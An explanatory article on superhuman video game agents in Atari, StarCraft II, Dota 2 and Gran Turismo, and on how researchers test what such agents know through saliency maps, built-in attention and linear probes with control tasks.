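# What has been learned from superhuman video game agents: StarCraft II, Gran Turismo, Dota 2 and Atari

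## The games, the agents and the kinds of knowledge they may hold

Superhuman video game agents are programs that have learned to play a video game at or above the level of leading human players. The best-known ones play the arcade games of the Atari 2600 console, the strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Their skill is stored in neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that training sets automatically. The network that plays Dota 2 has about 159 million of them. Nobody can read a strategy directly from these numbers, so researchers use knowledge extraction, which means any method that turns what a trained agent has learned into something people can state, test or use.

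Strictly speaking, "superhuman" means better than the best human players under stated rules. The agents differ considerably in how far they meet that standard, and AlphaStar, one of the most famous, does not meet it.

### How an agent learns a game

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions. In Pong, a video version of table tennis, it observes the screen and moves one paddle up or down. It receives a reward of +1 for every point it wins and −1 for every point it loses. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase the total reward. At first the agent moves the paddle at random. After each stretch of play, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make the moves that led to winning points more likely.

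The policy is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into actions. If the ball is heading for the top corner, a good policy might give "up" a probability of 95%. The value function is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. It is high when the ball is about to get past the opponent and low when the ball is about to get past the agent's own paddle. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ^k, where γ (the discount factor) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 50 steps away counts for about 0.61 and a point 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. An agent trained with that setting has almost no reason to prepare for distant events.

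Many Atari agents estimate a separate value for each action. This action-value function, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The best possible Q satisfies an equation that Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, set out as the starting point of their own method:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

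Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. An untrained network does not satisfy the equation, and training reduces the difference between the two sides. The policy is to take the action with the largest Q, except for occasional random moves during training that keep exposing the agent to new situations.

Pong needs an opponent, and in self-play that opponent is a current or past copy of the agent, so the opposition improves as fast as the agent does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained this way can also settle on strategies that are not the best available.

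A single still picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. An agent can work out the direction by looking at the last few pictures together. A recurrent network has a more general solution, the hidden state, which is a set of numbers that carries information from one moment to the next. The hidden state might carry the ball's last position in Pong, or the location of an army that has moved out of view in a strategy game.

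### Atari

An Atari player watches a small colour screen and uses a joystick with one button. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind trained an agent called DQN (deep Q-network) to choose joystick actions from the raw pixels, without a hand-made description of the game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats this as a major step for reinforcement learning. A 2015 version learned 49 games with the same algorithm and settings, and its overall performance was comparable to that of a professional games tester. Each game had a separately trained network, so the DQN that plays Pong has no knowledge of Breakout. DQN learns from a store of its past play as well as from what has just happened, and according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched this store off.

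Atari games count points in very different units. Researchers therefore convert results into a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 and the professional tester gets 1, or 100%. The reference scores are fixed numbers, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists for the games of one common benchmark. How far above 100% an agent can climb depends heavily on the game:

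| Game | Random play | Human tester | Highest possible score | Highest possible human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,994% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −3,272 | 108% |

A perfect player is 8 percentage points above the tester in Skiing but at about thirty times the tester's level in Breakout. Games like Breakout therefore dominate any plain average, and an agent can average several thousand per cent while failing completely at a few games.

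Before 2020, the leading agents, MuZero and R2D2, beat the human tester in 51 and 52 of the 57 games in the standard set, and often learned nothing at all in the others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the tester in all 57. Agent57 trains 32 policies together. Some get an extra reward for unfamiliar situations, others are trained only on the game's own score, and a controller learns which ones to run. The agent passed the tester's score in 51 games within 5 billion frames (single screen images). Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The reward in Skiing arrives only at the end of the run, and Agent57 mastered the game with a discount factor near the top of its range of 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 90% of its value. Later agents needed much less experience,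 though the reduction varied by game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives scores for an agent called MEME. After 200 million frames, MEME had passed Agent57's final score in Asterix (about 862,000 points against 763,000) but had reached only a sixth of it in Alien.

Beating one professional tester is a modest standard. Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records for 58 Atari games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Agent57's median, over a largely overlapping set of games, is 1,933%. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, compared their agent with the world records. After a billion frames of training, it beat the records in 24 of 57 games, so it is superhuman in the strict sense in those games. Agent57's result across all 57 games shows that it can beat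 a competent professional.

By late 2026 most Atari research had moved from final scores to how much an agent learns from limited play. One benchmark allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues reached 0.96 of the human level on it by averaging the estimates of five networks, while BBF, the single-network agent they built on, scored 0.84. Both scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. To save computing time, the team trained both agents less intensively than the level at which BBF does best.

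Games with rare rewards remain hard under such limits. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested an agent, Wayfarer, on ten notoriously difficult games. Wayfarer discovers skills that last many steps, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder, and can choose one of them as a single decision. After 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, its median score was 0.69 of the human level. In Pitfall!, neither Wayfarer nor any agent they compared it with scored above zero. Agent57 beat the human tester in that game, but it used billions of frames from many copies of the game running in parallel.

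A fair part of this skill may not require a neural network. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write and revise ordinary programs for all 57 games. Each program read either the screen or the console's memory. With the better of the two inputs for each game, the median score was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two standard neural-network agents. The Breakout program reached the maximum score of 864. Anyone can read in its code how it locates the ball and paddle, computes where the ball will land, and shifts its aim when the ball is stuck in a loop that hits no bricks. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the best run scored only 400 points, by following one fixed route and hardly reacting to the game. These programs are a useful contrast for knowledge extraction because they show what an explicit account of Atari skill can look like.

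### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, usually for two players. Each player gathers resources, builds an army from one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Players cannot see most of what their opponent does. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an agent that views the map through a movable camera, much as a person does, and chooses among up to 10^26 possible actions at each step. The developers capped it at 22 actions per five seconds to keep its speed comparable to a human's. They trained one network for each race, first by imitating human games and then by self-play within a league of agents, some of which served only to expose the weaknesses of others.

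AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, so up to one in 500 was at its level or above, and it would have to beat those players to count as superhuman. An earlier version had beaten strong professionals in private and then lost its live professional match, as OpenAI (2019) pointed out when announcing its Dota 2 result. Of the professionals who advised DeepMind, Dario "TLO" Wünsch found the final agent's control excellent but said that it "doesn't feel superhuman", and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz could still spot weaknesses.

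### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the central building of the other base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and earns gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the game. At each step the agent receives about 16,000 numbers and categories, such as the health and position of every visible unit, rather than an image of the screen. It then picks one of 8,000 to 80,000 actions. A 45-minute match contains about 20,000 steps.

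Five copies of one network play the five heroes, each with its own hidden state. The network's core is a recurrent layer of 4,096 units. It trained by self-play, with the latest version facing itself in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. The goal was to win, but the reward also included signals such as resource gathering and hero deaths, because wins alone come too rarely to learn from efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the agent played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months.

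On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Its play was superhuman, but in a restricted version of Dota 2. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had tried pools of up to 25 heroes, but with the added heroes the agent reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and in what order to learn abilities.

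Two games are also a small sample. OpenAI then let the public play against the agent for four days, and the agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without them, the agent won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

### Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sport is a racing simulator for the PlayStation 4 with detailed car physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent from Sony AI. Sophy receives measurements from the game instead of images: the speed and tyre load of its own car, the positions and movements of nearby cars, and the edges and centre line of the track for about the next six seconds of driving. Ten times a second, it sets the steering and a single control that combines throttle and brake. Sophy learned by reinforcement learning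 against a mix of opponents, and in October 2021 four copies of it beat a team of four of the world's best drivers. Wurman and colleagues claim superhuman skill for three combinations of car and track, in both lap times and that team race, but not for race strategy, which they name as the agent's weak point.

### Five meanings of "what does the agent know?"

A win is evidence that an agent is skilled, but it doesn't show what the skill consists of. What an agent "knows" can mean any of five things: what its designers supplied, what its network encodes, what it uses to choose an action, what its play shows, or what people can learn from it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its survey on a related distinction, between the structure that a game or its designers provide and what the AI learns. The five answers can differ even for something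 as simple as knowing that an enemy is near.

In Dota 2, the designers gave OpenAI Five the distance from its hero to each unit in view as one of its inputs. An Atari agent gets only pixels, so any measure of distance inside its network is learned.

A network encodes a fact if the fact can be read from its internal activity. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict the fact from the network's internal numbers. If a probe recovered the distance of a visible enemy from OpenAI Five, it would show little, because that distance is already among the inputs. Recovering the distance of an enemy that had walked out of sight some seconds earlier would show more, provided that the input held no record of where that enemy was last seen. The information would then have to be stored in the network's hidden state.

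An agent can encode a fact without acting on it. In OpenAI Five, one recurrent layer feeds both the policy and the value function, so the encoded distance to an enemy might improve the estimate of who is winning without affecting where the hero walks. The agent uses a fact if changing its encoding inside the network changes the agent's behaviour. To test this, an experimenter has to intervene on the network, for example by altering its internal activity so that a distant enemy registers as near, and check whether the hero retreats.

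Spectators see only how an agent plays, so they can misjudge what it knows. A hero that backs off each time an enemy approaches may seem to know about the enemy, but it may be reacting to something that tends to happen at the same time, such as its own falling health. Spectators can also misjudge where a behaviour came from. When the hero buys protective equipment before a fight, for example, it is following a script that people wrote.

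A rule that correctly describes an agent may still be of no help to a human player. OpenAI Five receives all the visible information at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to collect it. If the agent decided when to retreat from the exact positions of nine other heroes, a person would find that rule almost impossible to use.

All five answers can differ within a single case. Suppose the hero actually retreats whenever its health falls below a third, and nearby enemies cause most of the damage. The designers supplied the hero's distance from enemies and a probe finds it, but intervening on it doesn't change how the hero moves. Spectators see the hero keep away from enemies. A beginner who copies this habit may well play better, even though the agent follows a different rule.

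## What Atari agents look at, and whether saliency maps explain them

An Atari agent receives every pixel of the screen at once and has no gaze to follow, so the parts it "looks at" are those that most affect its output. A saliency map is a picture that marks these parts, usually with a coloured glow over the game. Such maps suit Atari agents because these agents take images as input, unlike OpenAI Five and Gran Turismo Sophy.

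Researchers make saliency maps in several ways. Gradient methods calculate how much a very small change in each pixel would change the output. Relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. Perturbation methods alter part of the screen and measure how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced a perturbation method that is widely used for game agents.

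### How the blur method works

The network in these experiments has a hidden state and produces both a policy and a value estimate. For the policy, it first gives each action a raw score (a logit). It then turns the scores into probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on the current screen and record the raw score of every action.
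2. Pick a point on the screen and blur a small round patch around it. The rest of the screen, all earlier screens and the hidden state carried over from them stay as they were.
3. Run the network again on the altered screen.
4. Score the patch by half the squared change in the raw scores.
5. Repeat for every fifth pixel across and down. On the 80 × 80 screen that these agents receive, this makes 256 patches.

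If *z* is an action's raw score on the original screen and *z′* its raw score after blurring, the saliency of a patch is

S = ½ × sum over all actions of (z − z′)²

Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is. A grey square would too, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to. The same procedure gives a map for the value function, with the value estimate in place of the raw scores.

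The following example uses invented numbers for an agent that plays Pong with three actions.

| Screen | Up | Stay | Down | Saliency of the patch | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | – | 79% |
| Ball blurred | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | ½ × (1² + 0² + 1²) = 1.0 | 51% |
| Empty corner blurred | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 | ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 | 77% |
| Opponent's paddle blurred | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5 | 79% |

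The ball is 200 times as salient as the empty corner, which fits its effect on the probabilities. The opponent's paddle is the most salient patch, but blurring it doesn't change what the agent does, because the blur raises all three scores equally and the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

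### What the maps showed in three games

Greydanus and colleagues' agents scored well above the human baselines in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. In Pong, the agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The saliency maps showed that while the ball was approaching, the agent's own paddle was highly salient and the ball was hardly salient. After the kill shot, the saliency moved to the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent by learning a precise series of moves that works because the game always unfolds the same way. Before seeing the maps, they had supposed from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

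The same maps could also arise because the network may not need a sharp picture of the ball in every frame. The method blurs only the newest screen, and the hidden state still carries information about where the ball was a moment earlier. The team could have distinguished between the two explanations by altering the ball's path or the opponent's behaviour, but did not.

In Space Invaders, one alien lit up in the policy map, then in the value map, and then the agent shot it. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent picks out individual targets instead of firing at dense groups. In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall so that the ball can bounce around above it and score quickly. Little lit up in the value map before the tunnelling began. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall lit up and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. The researchers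 described this as the agent entering a "tunnelling mode".

These readings can't be checked against a known right answer, so the team built a test case that has one. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen and set their brightness to show which move a strong expert agent would make. They trained one agent to copy the expert with these hints, and a control agent with random values in the same pixels. Both reached at least the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the maps showed strong saliency on the hint pixels only for the agent that could rely on them. The method can therefore detect that an agent depends heavily on a particular part of the screen. The experiment doesn't test readings such as "aiming" or "tunnelling", which are claims about more than location.

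The maps also helped non-experts. Thirty-one students watched videos of the two agents playing Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 15 chose the agent that relied on hints and 11 chose the control. With maps, the counts were 8 and 18. Every student saw the videos without maps first, so the second viewing may account for part of the change.

A saliency map marks a place on the screen but doesn't identify what the network detects there. Researchers can examine single neurons to find out. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides trained agents from seven algorithms on 55 games, with tools for inspecting them. One tool makes videos of every neuron's activity during play. The team used it to find a neuron that responds to submarines in an agent playing Seaquest, an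 underwater shooting game. They confirmed this by searching the agent's screens for the image patches that activated the neuron most. Agents from two evolutionary algorithms, which learn by random variation and selection, had no such neuron. Networks trained with gradients also gave the newest screen more weight than the three before it, while the evolutionary networks showed no such difference. The submarine neuron is evidence that the network encodes submarines, but the team did not switch it off to see whether the agent's play changed, so its effect on play is unknown.

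### Agents with built-in attention

Another approach is to design the network so that it produces a map as part of choosing its action. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built such an agent for 57 Atari games. A vision network turns the screen into a grid of 27 × 20 cells, each holding numbers that describe its content and position. The agent then produces four queries, which are lists of numbers, from its hidden state. It compares each query with every cell to give the cells weights that add up to 1, and sums the cells' contents in proportion to those weights. The part of the network that chooses the action gets information about the current screen only through these four sums, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing.

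Despite this restriction, the agent's median human-normalised score was 407%, compared with 285% for a strong network without attention. The agent attended mostly to the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. In Ms. Pac-Man, it attended to the paths ahead of the character. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it often attended to a spot some distance from the player and moved when a ball or bullet crossed it. The researchers called these spots "trip wires".

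Mott and colleagues ran two tests of whether the agent uses what it attends to. In one, they pasted an image of a fish into Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and it approached, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. In the other test, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero. Scores in four games stayed about the same, so the agent was not relying on the faintly attended areas.

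These tests give better support than a map alone. They still leave some doubt about which objects matter, because each cell of the grid mixes information from neighbouring pixels and earlier screens. They also don't test the idea of a trip wire. An experimenter could test it by placing a bullet just before or just beyond the attended spot and seeing when the agent moves.

### Comparison with human eye movements

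Several researchers have compared the maps with records of where people look while playing. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added an attention layer to a standard Atari network and compared several designs on five games. One of their measures rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the map's values at the points where people looked, so a score of 0 means chance. The design with the sharpest maps scored 1.39 in Breakout but −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders. No design was best across the games. The researchers write that all of them did better than chance, but those two negative scores are below chance.

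*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the blur method to agents for six games. It compared the resulting maps with the predictions of a human gaze model rather than with recorded gaze, because agents get into situations that good human players avoid. The average correlation between the maps and predicted gaze was 0.17 for untrained networks and 0.32 after training. It rose along with the agents' scores, but many other quantities also rise during training. Stronger evidence of a link is that, among trained agents from several other algorithms, those with more human-like maps also tended to score higher (an average correlation of 0.63 across five games).

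Guo and colleagues also used gaze to sort the agents' mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less human-like than usual just before a lost life, and in one example the agent's map missed an enemy that the model of human gaze marked. They call this kind of mistake bad perception. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps before a lost life were more human-like than usual, and the agent ran into a ghost that its map had marked, which they call bad policy.

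Human gaze is a doubtful test of whether a saliency map is correct. People can track things without looking at them, and an agent may play well using information that people ignore. A correct map of the hint-pixel agent would match human gaze poorly, since a person playing Breakout watches the ball.

### Whether a map reflects the network

More basically, a saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested this for five perturbation methods on DQN agents in four games. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change greatly at each step. Randomizing the output layer changed the blur method's maps relatively little, even though that layer most directly affects the choice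 of action.

This happens because the formula adds up the changes in value for all the actions. A change that makes the whole situation look better or worse, as with the opponent's paddle in the invented example, moves all of DQN's action values together. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

Their other test starts with a fully obscured screen and uncovers the most salient pixels first. If the map is right, the network's original output should return quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. In one version, the researchers hid the screen with random noise and measured how strongly the network preferred its original action. Maps of random numbers beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders until the researchers changed how two of the methods altered the screen. A map's quality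 therefore depends on the kind of perturbation and on whether the aim is to explain the agent's choice of action or its estimate of how well it is doing.

### Turning a map into a testable claim

Even a saliency map that reflects the network faithfully can lead people to wrong conclusions. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but the papers had tested only three of the 46 claims with further experiments. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

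They recommend stating every such claim in one form:

*A set of objects* is salient ⟹ the agent has learned *a representation*, which results in *a behaviour*.

For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball there. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, a tunnel somewhere else should also be salient.

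Testing predictions like this requires changing the game itself. Blurring produces pictures the game could never show, and it doesn't move a tunnel or an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore used ToyBox, which has versions of several Atari games that let them set the position of every object. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, and made gradient, blur and object-masking maps for the same altered situations.

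**The tunnel in Breakout.** The team slid the wall of bricks sideways, and the tunnel with it. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. They then mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle together, which keeps their relative positions, and the saliency pattern still changed. The strong saliency in the original picture therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, which counts against the claim that the agent has a general idea of a tunnel. The agent may still aim at tunnels, because this test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

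In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The agent may use the score as a clock to look up the next move on a memorised route. Researchers changed the display in four ways: resetting the score to zero every few steps, showing random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. The changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because it died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before under all four. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was no higher than 0.29 for any of the three kinds of saliency map. The maps correctly indicated that the agent depends on the score, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would harm it.

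In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. The blur maps from 1,000 frames of ordinary play gave this some support, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. The team then moved the enemies nearer and farther away. The correlation almost vanished for three of them, and it was −0.13 and +0.13 for the other two. Distance itself had little or no effect on saliency, so the pattern in ordinary play probably came from something correlated with distance.

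Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it without further experiments.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

The maps are still useful under this conclusion, which defenders of the method largely accept. Guo and colleagues cite the critique and suggest looking first at the situations where an agent's map differs most from human gaze, then changing the game to test the hypotheses that result.

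Greydanus and colleagues had already found a saliency map useful in one case. Their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents had low saliency on the ghosts, which led the researchers to examine the game's rewards. They noticed that agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost, which anyone can check without a saliency map.

Two of the three tested claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues came from Annasamy and Sycara, who also formed hypotheses from saliency maps and then tested them by changing the game. They suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. When they placed an extra pellet right next to its usual route, the agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent seemed biased towards shooting from the far left. When they turned the triangular formation of enemies upside down, the agent kept to the same approach and failed to clear them.

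### Work from 2025 and 2026

Among recent studies, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to meeting the standard of Atrey, Clary and Jensen. It used relevance propagation and added up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 screens, rather than interpreting single pictures. This gives each agent a profile, such as 60% of its saliency on the bricks and the rest on the ball, paddle and score. The study followed these profiles through training for ten agents from each of four algorithms.

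In Breakout, all the agents first moved their attention towards the ball and paddle. Those trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention. For A2C and PPO, two algorithms that train a policy directly, the bricks' share stayed at about 20%. When the bricks were recoloured, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

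The team also built a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned rewards from only one ball, and others from both. In 100 trials, each agent could reach either ball but not both, and the agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. The main profile results also held with three other kinds of saliency map.

Beylier and colleagues connect saliency to behaviour through controlled changes, which most of the earlier claims lacked. Their Breakout result supports the modest claim that some agents depend on how the bricks look. It doesn't settle what those agents have learned about bricks, because recolouring leaves the layout of the game unchanged. DQN and QR-DQN are more fragile than A2C and PPO, but they also differ from them in many ways besides attention, and one of those differences could be the reason. Failures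 in altered games are common among Atari agents, as a later section describes. The Pong result is stronger, since the agents differed only in their rewards and the researchers measured a choice the agents made.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the hint-pixel experiment, and could do so only because they had put the answer there themselves. To provide many more known answers, Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software that gradient methods can run through. It matches a standard Atari emulator exactly, in both memory and picture, on all 64 games they tried. A researcher can use a gradient method to identify which byte of memory produced a certain pixel, then check the result against the console's known workings. So far the team has tried this only for the path from the joystick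 to the screen. Because the method is explaining the console and not an agent, one that passes would still need testing on a trained agent.

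## What an agent's internal state encodes

Researchers look for what an agent has remembered or worked out by fitting probes to its network's internal activity. A saliency map can't show this because it marks places on the screen.

### How a linear probe works

The researcher lets the trained agent play and records two things at every moment. One is the internal activity *z*, a list of numbers such as the hidden state. The other is the fact *c*, which is 1 if it is true at that moment and 0 if it is false, and which the researcher takes from the game's own software. The agent's network stays fixed from then on. A linear probe multiplies each number in *z* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b* (the bias), and converts the sum into a probability:

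p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)), where w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that make the following penalty as small as possible, on average over the recorded moments:

−[ c × log p + (1 − c) × log(1 − p) ]

The penalty is large when the probe gives a wrong answer a high probability. The researcher then tests the probe on play that wasn't used to fit it. Holding back whole games is best, because two moments a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, and a probe fitted on one could get the other right by memorizing the first.

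In an invented example, an agent's hidden state has only two numbers, and the fact to be read from them is "my teammate is holding the flag". The fitted weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is −0.5.

| Moment in an unseen game | z₁ | z₂ | w·z + b | Probability | Teammate has the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% | Yes |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 80% | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% | No |
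| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 35% | No |
| E | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 25% | No |

If any output above 50% counts as "yes", the probe is right 80% of the time, but always answering "no" would be right 60% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes reinforcement learning agents in tasks with a known hidden state, therefore measures how much of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy a probe closes. Here that is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 50%.

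Two other measures are common in game research. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" moments and the accuracy on "no" moments. In the example, the probe gets 2 of 2 "yes" moments and 2 of 3 "no" moments right, so its balanced accuracy is 83%. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" moment gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" moment. In the example it is 100%, since A and B both rank above the other three. Guessing gives 50% on both measures. The same probe can score anywhere from 50% to 100% depending on the measure, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

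### Controls that give a score meaning

A probe's high score may have little to do with what the agent learned. Fitting the same probe to the raw observations shows whether the fact it predicts was already easy to read from them. Fitting it to an untrained network is a separate check, because even random weights mix the inputs in ways that can make some facts easier to read.

The probe may also have learned the answer by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in a language network. They gave each distinct word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. On the real task, naming parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a more flexible probe, with an extra layer, scored 97.3%. On the random labels, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Because the flexible probe could memorise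 most of the random labels, its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and random scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one.

Researchers disagree about how to scramble the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label creates a fairly trivial task, unlike real language. Games also have no obvious counterpart to a word, since a complex game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a method that would suit games better. It pairs the network's activity in one sequence with the labels from another, so the labels keep their natural pattern over time but have no connection to the activity. On a task with two equally common answers, probes fitted to these mismatched labels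 were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time, while probes fitted to the correctly matched labels were almost always right.

A more flexible probe is useful alongside a linear one. If both score equally well, the fact can be read from the agent's activations as a simple weighted sum. If the flexible probe does clearly better, the activations may encode some of the information nonlinearly, or the probe may be computing it itself.

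### A three-way comparison in simulated football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) used several of these comparisons on the same agent in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*. They trained simulated humanoids with 56 controllable joint movements to play two-against-two football. The agents learned to run by imitating recordings of people, practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and then played full matches for six weeks. There is no human score to compare them with, because nobody can control such a body with an ordinary game controller.

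Like OpenAI Five, these agents receive measurements instead of pixels. Liu and colleagues labelled 500,000 moments with yes/no facts about the match and fitted three probes for each fact: a linear probe on the raw observations, a linear probe on the hidden state, and a flexible probe on the hidden state. The raw observations covered five consecutive steps so that the probe might be able to estimate speeds. The scores are balanced accuracies.

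| Fact | Linear, raw observations | Linear, hidden state | Flexible, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Agent is the player closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ball is within 2 m of the opponents' goal | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Agent is shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Agent is dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
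| Opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The first column shows that the agent's own fall was already plain from the inputs, so the probes' high accuracy on it isn't evidence that the network learned it. Being closest to the ball, by contrast, depends on comparing four distances, which a weighted sum of coordinates can't do, and the network's hidden state contains something close to the result of that comparison. The flexible probe does no better than the linear probe there, but for dribbling it finds a good deal that the linear probe misses.

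Of the 39 facts with published scores, 36 were easier to read from the hidden state than from the raw observations. Two of the three exceptions concern other players' falls. Liu and colleagues suggest that these falls may matter less to the agent's behaviour. If so, the network has discarded some of the information in its input.

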